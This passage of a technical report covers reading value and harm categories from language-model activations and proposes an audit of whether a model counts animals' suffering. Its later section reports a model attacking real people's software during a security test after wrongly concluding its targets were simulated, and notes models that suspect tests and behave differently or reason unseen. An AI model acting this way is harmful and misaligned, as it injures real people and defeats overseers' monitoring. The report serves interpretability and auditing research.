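| Instruction-tuned model, best steering method | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The hierarchy score comes closest to the subject of this report, but it still measures similarity. There is no vector for a family or a larger group, so the test can't show whether a value falls under one. Families are also neighbours on the circle, so a perfect circle without any groups would score well on the hierarchy too. The reported significance levels, as low as 10⁻¹³, are calculated as if the 190 pairs of values were independent, although they all come from the same 20 vectors. Shuffling the names of the values would be a fairer test.

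The result also depends on how the vectors are extracted. The vectors in the table come from differences between activations for contrasting answers. Abootorabi and colleagues also trained vectors directly to change the model's answers. The trained vectors steered the model about as well, but they matched neither the circle nor the hierarchy.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a similar circle among vectors for ten values. Two dimensions captured 72.5 percent of the variation between them, compared with about 22 percent expected for ten unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space. If values form a circle, a hyperbolic map is a poor choice, because hyperbolic space suits trees, and four evenly spaced points on a ring are as unlike a tree as four points can be.

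In *Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding*, Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless use hyperbolic space to represent emotion, stance, thinking style and intention. They found a δ of about 1 percent of the diameter in their data and took this as a sign of hierarchy, but points that are all equally far apart have an even lower δ. They also argue that flat space is too crowded for these categories, because GPT-4o labelled all four correctly for only 5.7 percent of posts. A model that got each label right 49 percent of the time, independently of the others, would do equally well without any crowding.

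### Harm as one direction

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, weapons and employment scams. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the probes' combined squared length.

If the 55 directions really were the same, the half-spaces of the categories would form a chain. Every text about weapons might then also count as an employment scam, or the reverse, depending only on the thresholds. More plausibly, the directions look alike because of the comparison texts. Each probe contrasted ten harmful prompts from one dataset with ten safe prompts from another, and all the probes used the same safe prompts, so they may have learned a difference in style between the datasets. Their accuracy fell from 90 percent on similar prompts to 65 percent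 on new datasets, which fits this explanation.

Sharing the safe prompts may not be the whole cause. If k vectors of equal length all have the same cosine c with one another, their main direction accounts for a share of

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,c}{k}$$

With 55 vectors, a share of 95 percent requires a cosine of about 0.95, but Reblitz-Richardson's shared neutral sentences produced only 0.53. Training probes for 55 harmless topics against the same ten prompts would show how much of the result depends on harm.

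A region fitted at one layer may also fail at another, because the direction that represents a concept may change between layers. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction for self-harm rotates substantially between early and late layers.

### Safety polytopes

A method called Safety as Polytope uses several boundaries at once. A polytope here is the region that remains when several half-spaces overlap. If z is a vector of features computed from an activation, the safe region is

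$$S = \{z : \varphi_k \cdot z \le \xi_k \ \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, K\}$$

where each direction φ_k has a threshold ξ_k. A text counts as harmful if it crosses at least one boundary. Safe texts therefore occupy a convex region, much like a box with slanted sides, while harm is everything outside it. This reverses the approach of cones and boxes, where the region belongs to the concept itself.

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (July 2026), Uehara, Imai and colleagues fitted a separate polytope for each of 14 harm categories at layer 32 of Qwen3.5-9B. With features from a sparse autoencoder, two boundaries worked best for 12 of the categories. Accuracy was between 95 and 99 percent in the instruction-tuned model, but as low as 81 percent in the base model, for non-violent unethical behaviour.

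Uehara and colleagues suggest that harm has a simple linear boundary in this feature space. But they kept training the autoencoder together with the boundaries, which may have produced some of that simplicity. A boundary that is flat in the feature space can also be bent in the space of the original activations, because the autoencoder sets negative scores to zero.

Uehara and colleagues also tried cones, each containing the harmful texts around a central axis. In a single model for all categories, cones reached 95.6 percent accuracy and polytopes 94.0 percent. They attribute the gap to the unequal lengths of the polytopes' directions, which they corrected only for the cones. In the separate models, most cones opened to between 70 and 90 degrees from the axis, and a cone at 90 degrees is a half-space. The result is therefore weak evidence that harm categories are cone-shaped.

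The 14 categories include both terrorism and violence, but the study tests only whether each can be separated from safe text. Its classifiers could also be used to test whether violence contains terrorism, by counting how many texts about terrorism the violence classifier flags. A high count would need to be compared with the count for another category, such as privacy violations, because a classifier that flags anything harmful would make violence appear to contain every other category.

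### Social groups

Research on social groups mostly concerns what they are associated with. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) looks for stereotypes about age, disability and four other social categories in models' internal representations. A stereotype links a group to a trait rather than placing the group under a more general category.

Other studies examine model outputs. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) had six models rate people from 34 regions for warmth and competence. The correlations between the two ratings ranged from −0.56 to −0.16, so models tended to rate people from regions with higher warmth scores as less competent. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), the associations that GPT-4o mini and a Llama model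 gave for social groups formed tighter and more separate clusters than people's did. If activations follow the same pattern, a readout could find sharp boundaries between groups where people's categories overlap.

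## Auditing a model's value categories by their geometry

Suppose we want to know whether a language model places dogs, pigs, rats and goldfish under "beings whose suffering matters". If it does, we also want to know whether they belong there as animals or only as pets. A brief search found no published audit that reads such a category from a model's activations and tests what falls under it. *Speciesism in AI* covers the same subject but examines only models' answers. Uehara and colleagues fit regions to activations but use them to detect harmful text. An audit would have to combine methods that researchers have so far tested separately:

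| Step | Input | Output | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write rival hypotheses | the question | several small partial orders | the test cases fit more than one of them |
| 2. Gather contexts | varied text about each concept | an average activation per concept and layer | the wording gives the answer away |
| 3. Fit readouts | neutral concepts with a known hierarchy | four readouts for each layer | the map could reproduce any hierarchy |
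| 4. Select | branches left out of the fitting | one readout at one layer | the auditor picks the most striking result |
| 5. Score the animals | the selected readout | inclusion scores, with nulls | the scores follow tone or word frequency |
| 6. Edit a parent link | a direction for the parent | a change in behaviour, or none | the edit is too weak or changes too much |
| 7. Repeat | other versions of the model | a range of results | the readout changes more than the model |

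### Rival hypotheses

Call the category S. The plain concept "dog" can't settle the question, because if dogs fall under pet and pets fall under S, then dogs fall under S whether or not they have a link of their own. Shen and colleagues list this kind of inherited ancestry among the causes of false parent links between sparse features. The audit therefore needs dogs that are nobody's pets, and the same for the other species:

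| Hypothesis | Pet goldfish | Stray dog | Farmed pig | Wild rat | Wild goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all animals are in S | in | in | in | in | in |
| only mammals are | out | in | in | in | out |
| only pets are | in | out | out | out | out |
| only pets and dogs are | in | in | out | out | out |
| none of them are | out | out | out | out | out |

A pet dog would be a poor test case, since it belongs to S in every row except the last.

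The auditor should write these rows down before looking at any activations, because five yes-or-no results can form 32 patterns, and most are easy to explain afterwards. A second category, "beings that can suffer", is also worth including. Rats might fall inside that category but outside S, which would reflect a view about whose pain counts rather than a mistake about biology.

### Contexts that don't give the answer away

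Most current language models process text from left to right, so the activation at "dog" contains information only from that word and those before it. The animal's role should therefore come before its species, as in "the stray dog" rather than "the dog, which was a stray". The sentences about animals should avoid words like "pain" and "cruel", which would move the activation toward S whatever the animal. Each combination of species and role needs its own average, since a single average for "pig" would depend on the mix of texts.

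No single word names S, so its vector has to come from descriptions. One option is to take the activation at "creature" in sentences like "Its pain counts as much as anyone's, and the creature…". These sentences shouldn't name or hint at a species, or the vector for S will partly represent that species. The neutral concepts should include some that also need a description, such as "things that float", because a readout fitted only to nouns may fail on descriptions.

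### A fair comparison of readouts

The four readouts should differ in shape but have the same number of parameters. A simple way to arrange this is to compress each concept's average activation to 200 numbers, then multiply it by a matrix with 32 rows. Every readout gets 32 × 200 = 6,400 parameters, and only the meaning of the 32 resulting numbers differs:

| Readout | The 32 numbers for a concept | a falls under b when |
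|---|---|---|
| Order-embedding cone | 32 coordinates | a is at least as large as b in every coordinate |
| Box | 16 centres and 16 widths | a's range lies inside b's on all 16 axes |
| Hyperbolic cone | a point in 32 dimensions | a's point lies in b's cone |
| Plain linear | 16 numbers for its role as a child, 16 for its role as a parent | the dot product of a's child numbers and b's parent numbers passes a threshold |

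An unrestricted linear map could fit any hierarchy, so the compression is needed to limit the readout. With 1,000 neutral concepts, 6,400 parameters would have to produce 32,000 coordinates, and a good fit is no longer automatic. Two hundred dimensions is a reasonable starting point. When Sakata and colleagues varied the number of dimensions in their maps for Llama 3.1 8B, both accuracy and editing worked best with about 150 to 250. But they found that range on their test data, and a generic compression could discard dimensions that their maps would have kept.

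Equal parameters don't guarantee a fair comparison, as the safety classifiers of Uehara and colleagues show. Besides the half-spaces and cones described above, they fitted cylinders to the same activations, with 36 of each shape:

| Shape | Accuracy | Safe texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces | 94.0% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Cylinders | 95.0% | 1.7% | 8.3% |

Across the 14 harm categories, the cones flagged an average of 3.8 percent of safe texts and missed an average of 5.7 percent of harmful ones. The accuracies are close, but the errors differ. One readout could look better or worse than another just because of its threshold, so the auditor should first set every readout to the same rate of false inclusions on neutral concepts.

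Some of the fitted shapes also collapsed into simpler ones. Of the 36 cylinders, 27 shrank to a radius of zero and worked only as slabs between two flat boundaries, while 9 of the 36 cones opened until they were half-spaces. The training schedule affected accuracy more than the choice of shape did. With a two-step schedule, the worst cone in the base model reached 53.5 percent accuracy, close to guessing. A three-step schedule brought every category to at least 93 percent. An auditor who tuned one readout carefully and the others carelessly could therefore make almost any shape score highest.

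The readout and layer should be selected using only neutral concepts, with whole branches held out. Four readouts and 30 layers give 120 combinations. If each independently had a 5 percent chance of showing a striking pattern for the animals by luck, at least one would do so 99.8 percent of the time. If a linear readout scores about as well as another readout on the held-out branches, the linear one is the better choice because it doesn't force its answers into a consistent order.

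### Scoring the animals

The selected readout then scores each animal under S. To test the effect of the sentence frame, the auditor can replace "pain" with "shadow" in the descriptions of S and score the animals under "beings whose shadow matters". If stray dogs score just as high there, their score under S is not evidence about suffering. Scoring sad descriptions of ruined houses under S would test whether emotional tone raises the score. Scoring words that match "rat" or "goldfish" in frequency and token length would show whether common words score higher regardless of category.

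The auditor can judge the result by comparing it with scores from invented categories. Suppose the auditor makes 999 of them, each from as many descriptions as S, and stray dogs score at least as high in four of them as in S. If S were just another invented category, the chance of it ranking that high would be 5 in 1,000.

Even a good readout will often miss the exact pattern. Suppose it accepts 90 percent of true inclusions and 5 percent of false ones, with independent errors. If all animals are in S, the readout will get all five test cases right only 59 percent of the time. Calculating how probable the observed pattern is under each hypothesis works better than requiring an exact match. If every case except the wild rat comes out as "in", the probability of that pattern is 0.066 if all animals are in S and 0.0019 if only pets and dogs are, which favours "all animals" by about 34 to 1.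 The true ratio is probably smaller, because errors on the two kinds of goldfish are likely to occur together. The model's actual order may also be missing from the table.

### How errors spread

A larger audit would map many categories at once, and then a single false link can do a lot of damage. If a readout wrongly places concept c under concept p, everything below c also falls under p and under everything above p. With D descendants of c and A ancestors of p, the number of affected inclusions is

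$$(D+1)(A+1)$$

Suppose the readout wrongly places livestock, which has 10 descendants, under pest, which has 3 ancestors. This one link can add 11 × 4 = 44 false inclusions, because livestock and each of its descendants now fall under pest and each of its ancestors. The number is lower if some of these inclusions were already true. For instance, if animal is an ancestor of pest, the 11 inclusions under animal are correct and 33 false ones remain.

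A false link that points downward is worse because it creates a loop. In the seven-concept hierarchy, accepting "every animal is a dog" merges animal, mammal, pet and dog into one concept and adds 14 false inclusions to the 11 true ones. A missing link also affects the concepts below it. If the readout misses the link from pet to S, every pet without another route to S is left out of S.

An audit of 200 concepts has 39,800 ordered pairs, so even a readout that wrongly accepts only one false pair in a thousand will produce about 40 false links. Cones and boxes with exact containment then automatically add every further inclusion those links imply. A plain linear readout keeps each error to one pair, but its answers may contradict each other. The auditor should therefore publish the separate pair scores alongside the completed hierarchy. Removing each accepted link in turn and counting how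 many inclusions disappear would also show which links should be tested in the most contexts and checked most closely by people.

### Editing a parent link

The auditor can test whether the model uses the category by editing an activation and seeing how its output changes. For example, when the model is advising a farmer about a farmed pig with a broken leg, the auditor can subtract the livestock direction from the activation at "pig" and add the pet direction. The advice should then show more concern for the pig's pain if only pets are in S, but change little if all animals are.

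A weakness of this test is that people pay for pets' veterinary care for reasons other than moral standing. A more direct edit adds the direction for S itself, but that might only make the text more sentimental. Applying the same edit to "lamp" in a prompt about a broken lamp would help to show whether it does. If the output expresses concern about the lamp's pain, the edit is adding tone. Random directions of the same length provide another control.

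The edited pig should also remain a pig and a mammal. But an edit that does nothing preserves these facts perfectly, and in tests by Sakata and colleagues, the method whose edits changed the least had the best preservation scores. The results should therefore report both change and preservation.

A failed edit wouldn't necessarily mean that the model doesn't use S. Sakata and colleagues found that maps fitted in one domain often still identified the right parents in another, but edits based on them mostly lost their effect. Directions learned from neutral concepts might likewise read S correctly but fail to steer the model. For editing, the auditor could fit separate directions on text about the treatment of animals, leaving out one species at a time for testing.

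Before comparing versions of a model, the auditor should repeat the audit on a single version with new samples of text and new random starting points. This shows how much the result varies when the model stays the same. Each new version needs its own fitted readout, because further training can move the directions. If the score for stray dogs falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but scores for neutral inclusions fall by as much, the readout has probably worsened, and how the model represents dogs may not have changed.

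### Encodes, uses, endorses

A model *encodes* an inclusion if a readout recovers it from activations better than it recovers invented inclusions. The model *uses* the inclusion if changing it changes what the model does. To *endorse* the inclusion, the model would also have to affirm it across differently worded questions, defend it against objections and act on it when doing so conflicts with another goal.

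The geometry of a model's value categories can't establish that the model endorses a view. To write a convincing speech for a character who thinks rats don't matter, a model has to represent that view, and probably has to use it. *Speciesism in AI* found a similar gap in models' answers, between recognising speciesist statements, which treat animals as less important because of their species, and condemning them. Llama 4 Maverick scored 89 percent on recognising them but only 42.6 percent on condemning them.

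| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The animals score no higher under S than under invented categories | this readout finds no such category at this layer | whether the model encodes S elsewhere or in another form |
| The inclusions beat the nulls, but edits have no effect | the model encodes them | whether it uses them through other directions |
| Edits also change behaviour as predicted | the model uses them in the tested tasks | whether it does so in other tasks, and whether it endorses them |
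| Answers and costly choices agree with the edits | the model's conduct is consistent with endorsement | whether this holds in deployment, and whether the view is right |

If the audit uses sparse features, absorption could also produce the result in the first row. A model that uses "only pets" isn't defective for that reason by itself. Some people hold roughly that view, and the audit can't determine whether a model should share it.

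### Asking, testing behaviour and translating activations

Asking the model takes much less work and needs no access to activations, and the answers are fairly repeatable. *Speciesism in AI* reports average standard deviations of 0.7 percentage points for recognising speciesism and 0.9 for moral judgement. But a related model can score lower on one measure and higher on the other. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was 11 percent less accurate than its chat model V3 at recognising speciesism but showed 8 percent more moral consideration for animals, so a single question would have missed one of these differences.

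A model's stated judgements can also differ from its actions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In simulated replays, the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. It often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. The failure partly concerned a value category, since someone classed as "simulated" loses the protection due to a real person. An audit that tested only whether the model believes harming people is wrong would have missed it.

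Behavioural tests deal with this by measuring what the model does. An auditor could ask an agent to clear a barn of animals and record whether it chooses painless methods as often for rats as for stray dogs. Such a test is closer than geometry to what people care about, but the agent's choice may depend on many factors, such as cost, local law or the wording of the task. The test also covers only the situations that someone thought to include.

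Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, says models now often suspect they are being tested. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. A model that recognises an animal-welfare test could answer carefully there and act differently elsewhere.

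Written reasoning is also becoming a weaker safeguard. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. These are good reasons to look at activations, although they may also change if the model suspects a test. The audit should therefore use ordinary text where possible and compare it with text that looks like a test.

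Another way to inspect a model is to translate its activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together, one to turn an activation into a written explanation and the other to rebuild the activation from that explanation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. After training, the rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

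The main advantage of the explanations over cones and boxes is that nobody has to name the categories in advance. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. During an audit, the explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data. The explanations also mentioned suspicion of a test more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, even where the model hadn't voiced that suspicion.

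The explanations can be wrong in their details. For a text about a royal dynasty, an explanation might include a king who doesn't appear in it. Claims that recur across neighbouring words are more reliable. The copy that writes the explanation also starts out with the model's general knowledge, so a remark about pain at the word "rat" could come from that copy and not from the activation. Counting such remarks would also measure association, whereas the audit is meant to test whether rats fall under S.

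Editing an explanation can test a claim, but it doesn't always work. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation of a half-finished rhyme, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Lindsey describes translation into text as tractable but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

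For now, translation seems most useful at the start of an audit, when it could suggest a hypothesis the auditor hadn't considered, such as that the model excludes wild rats because it classes them as pests. A geometric readout could then measure whether farmed pigs and stray dogs follow the same pattern, and behavioural tests could show whether that pattern affects how the model treats these animals.
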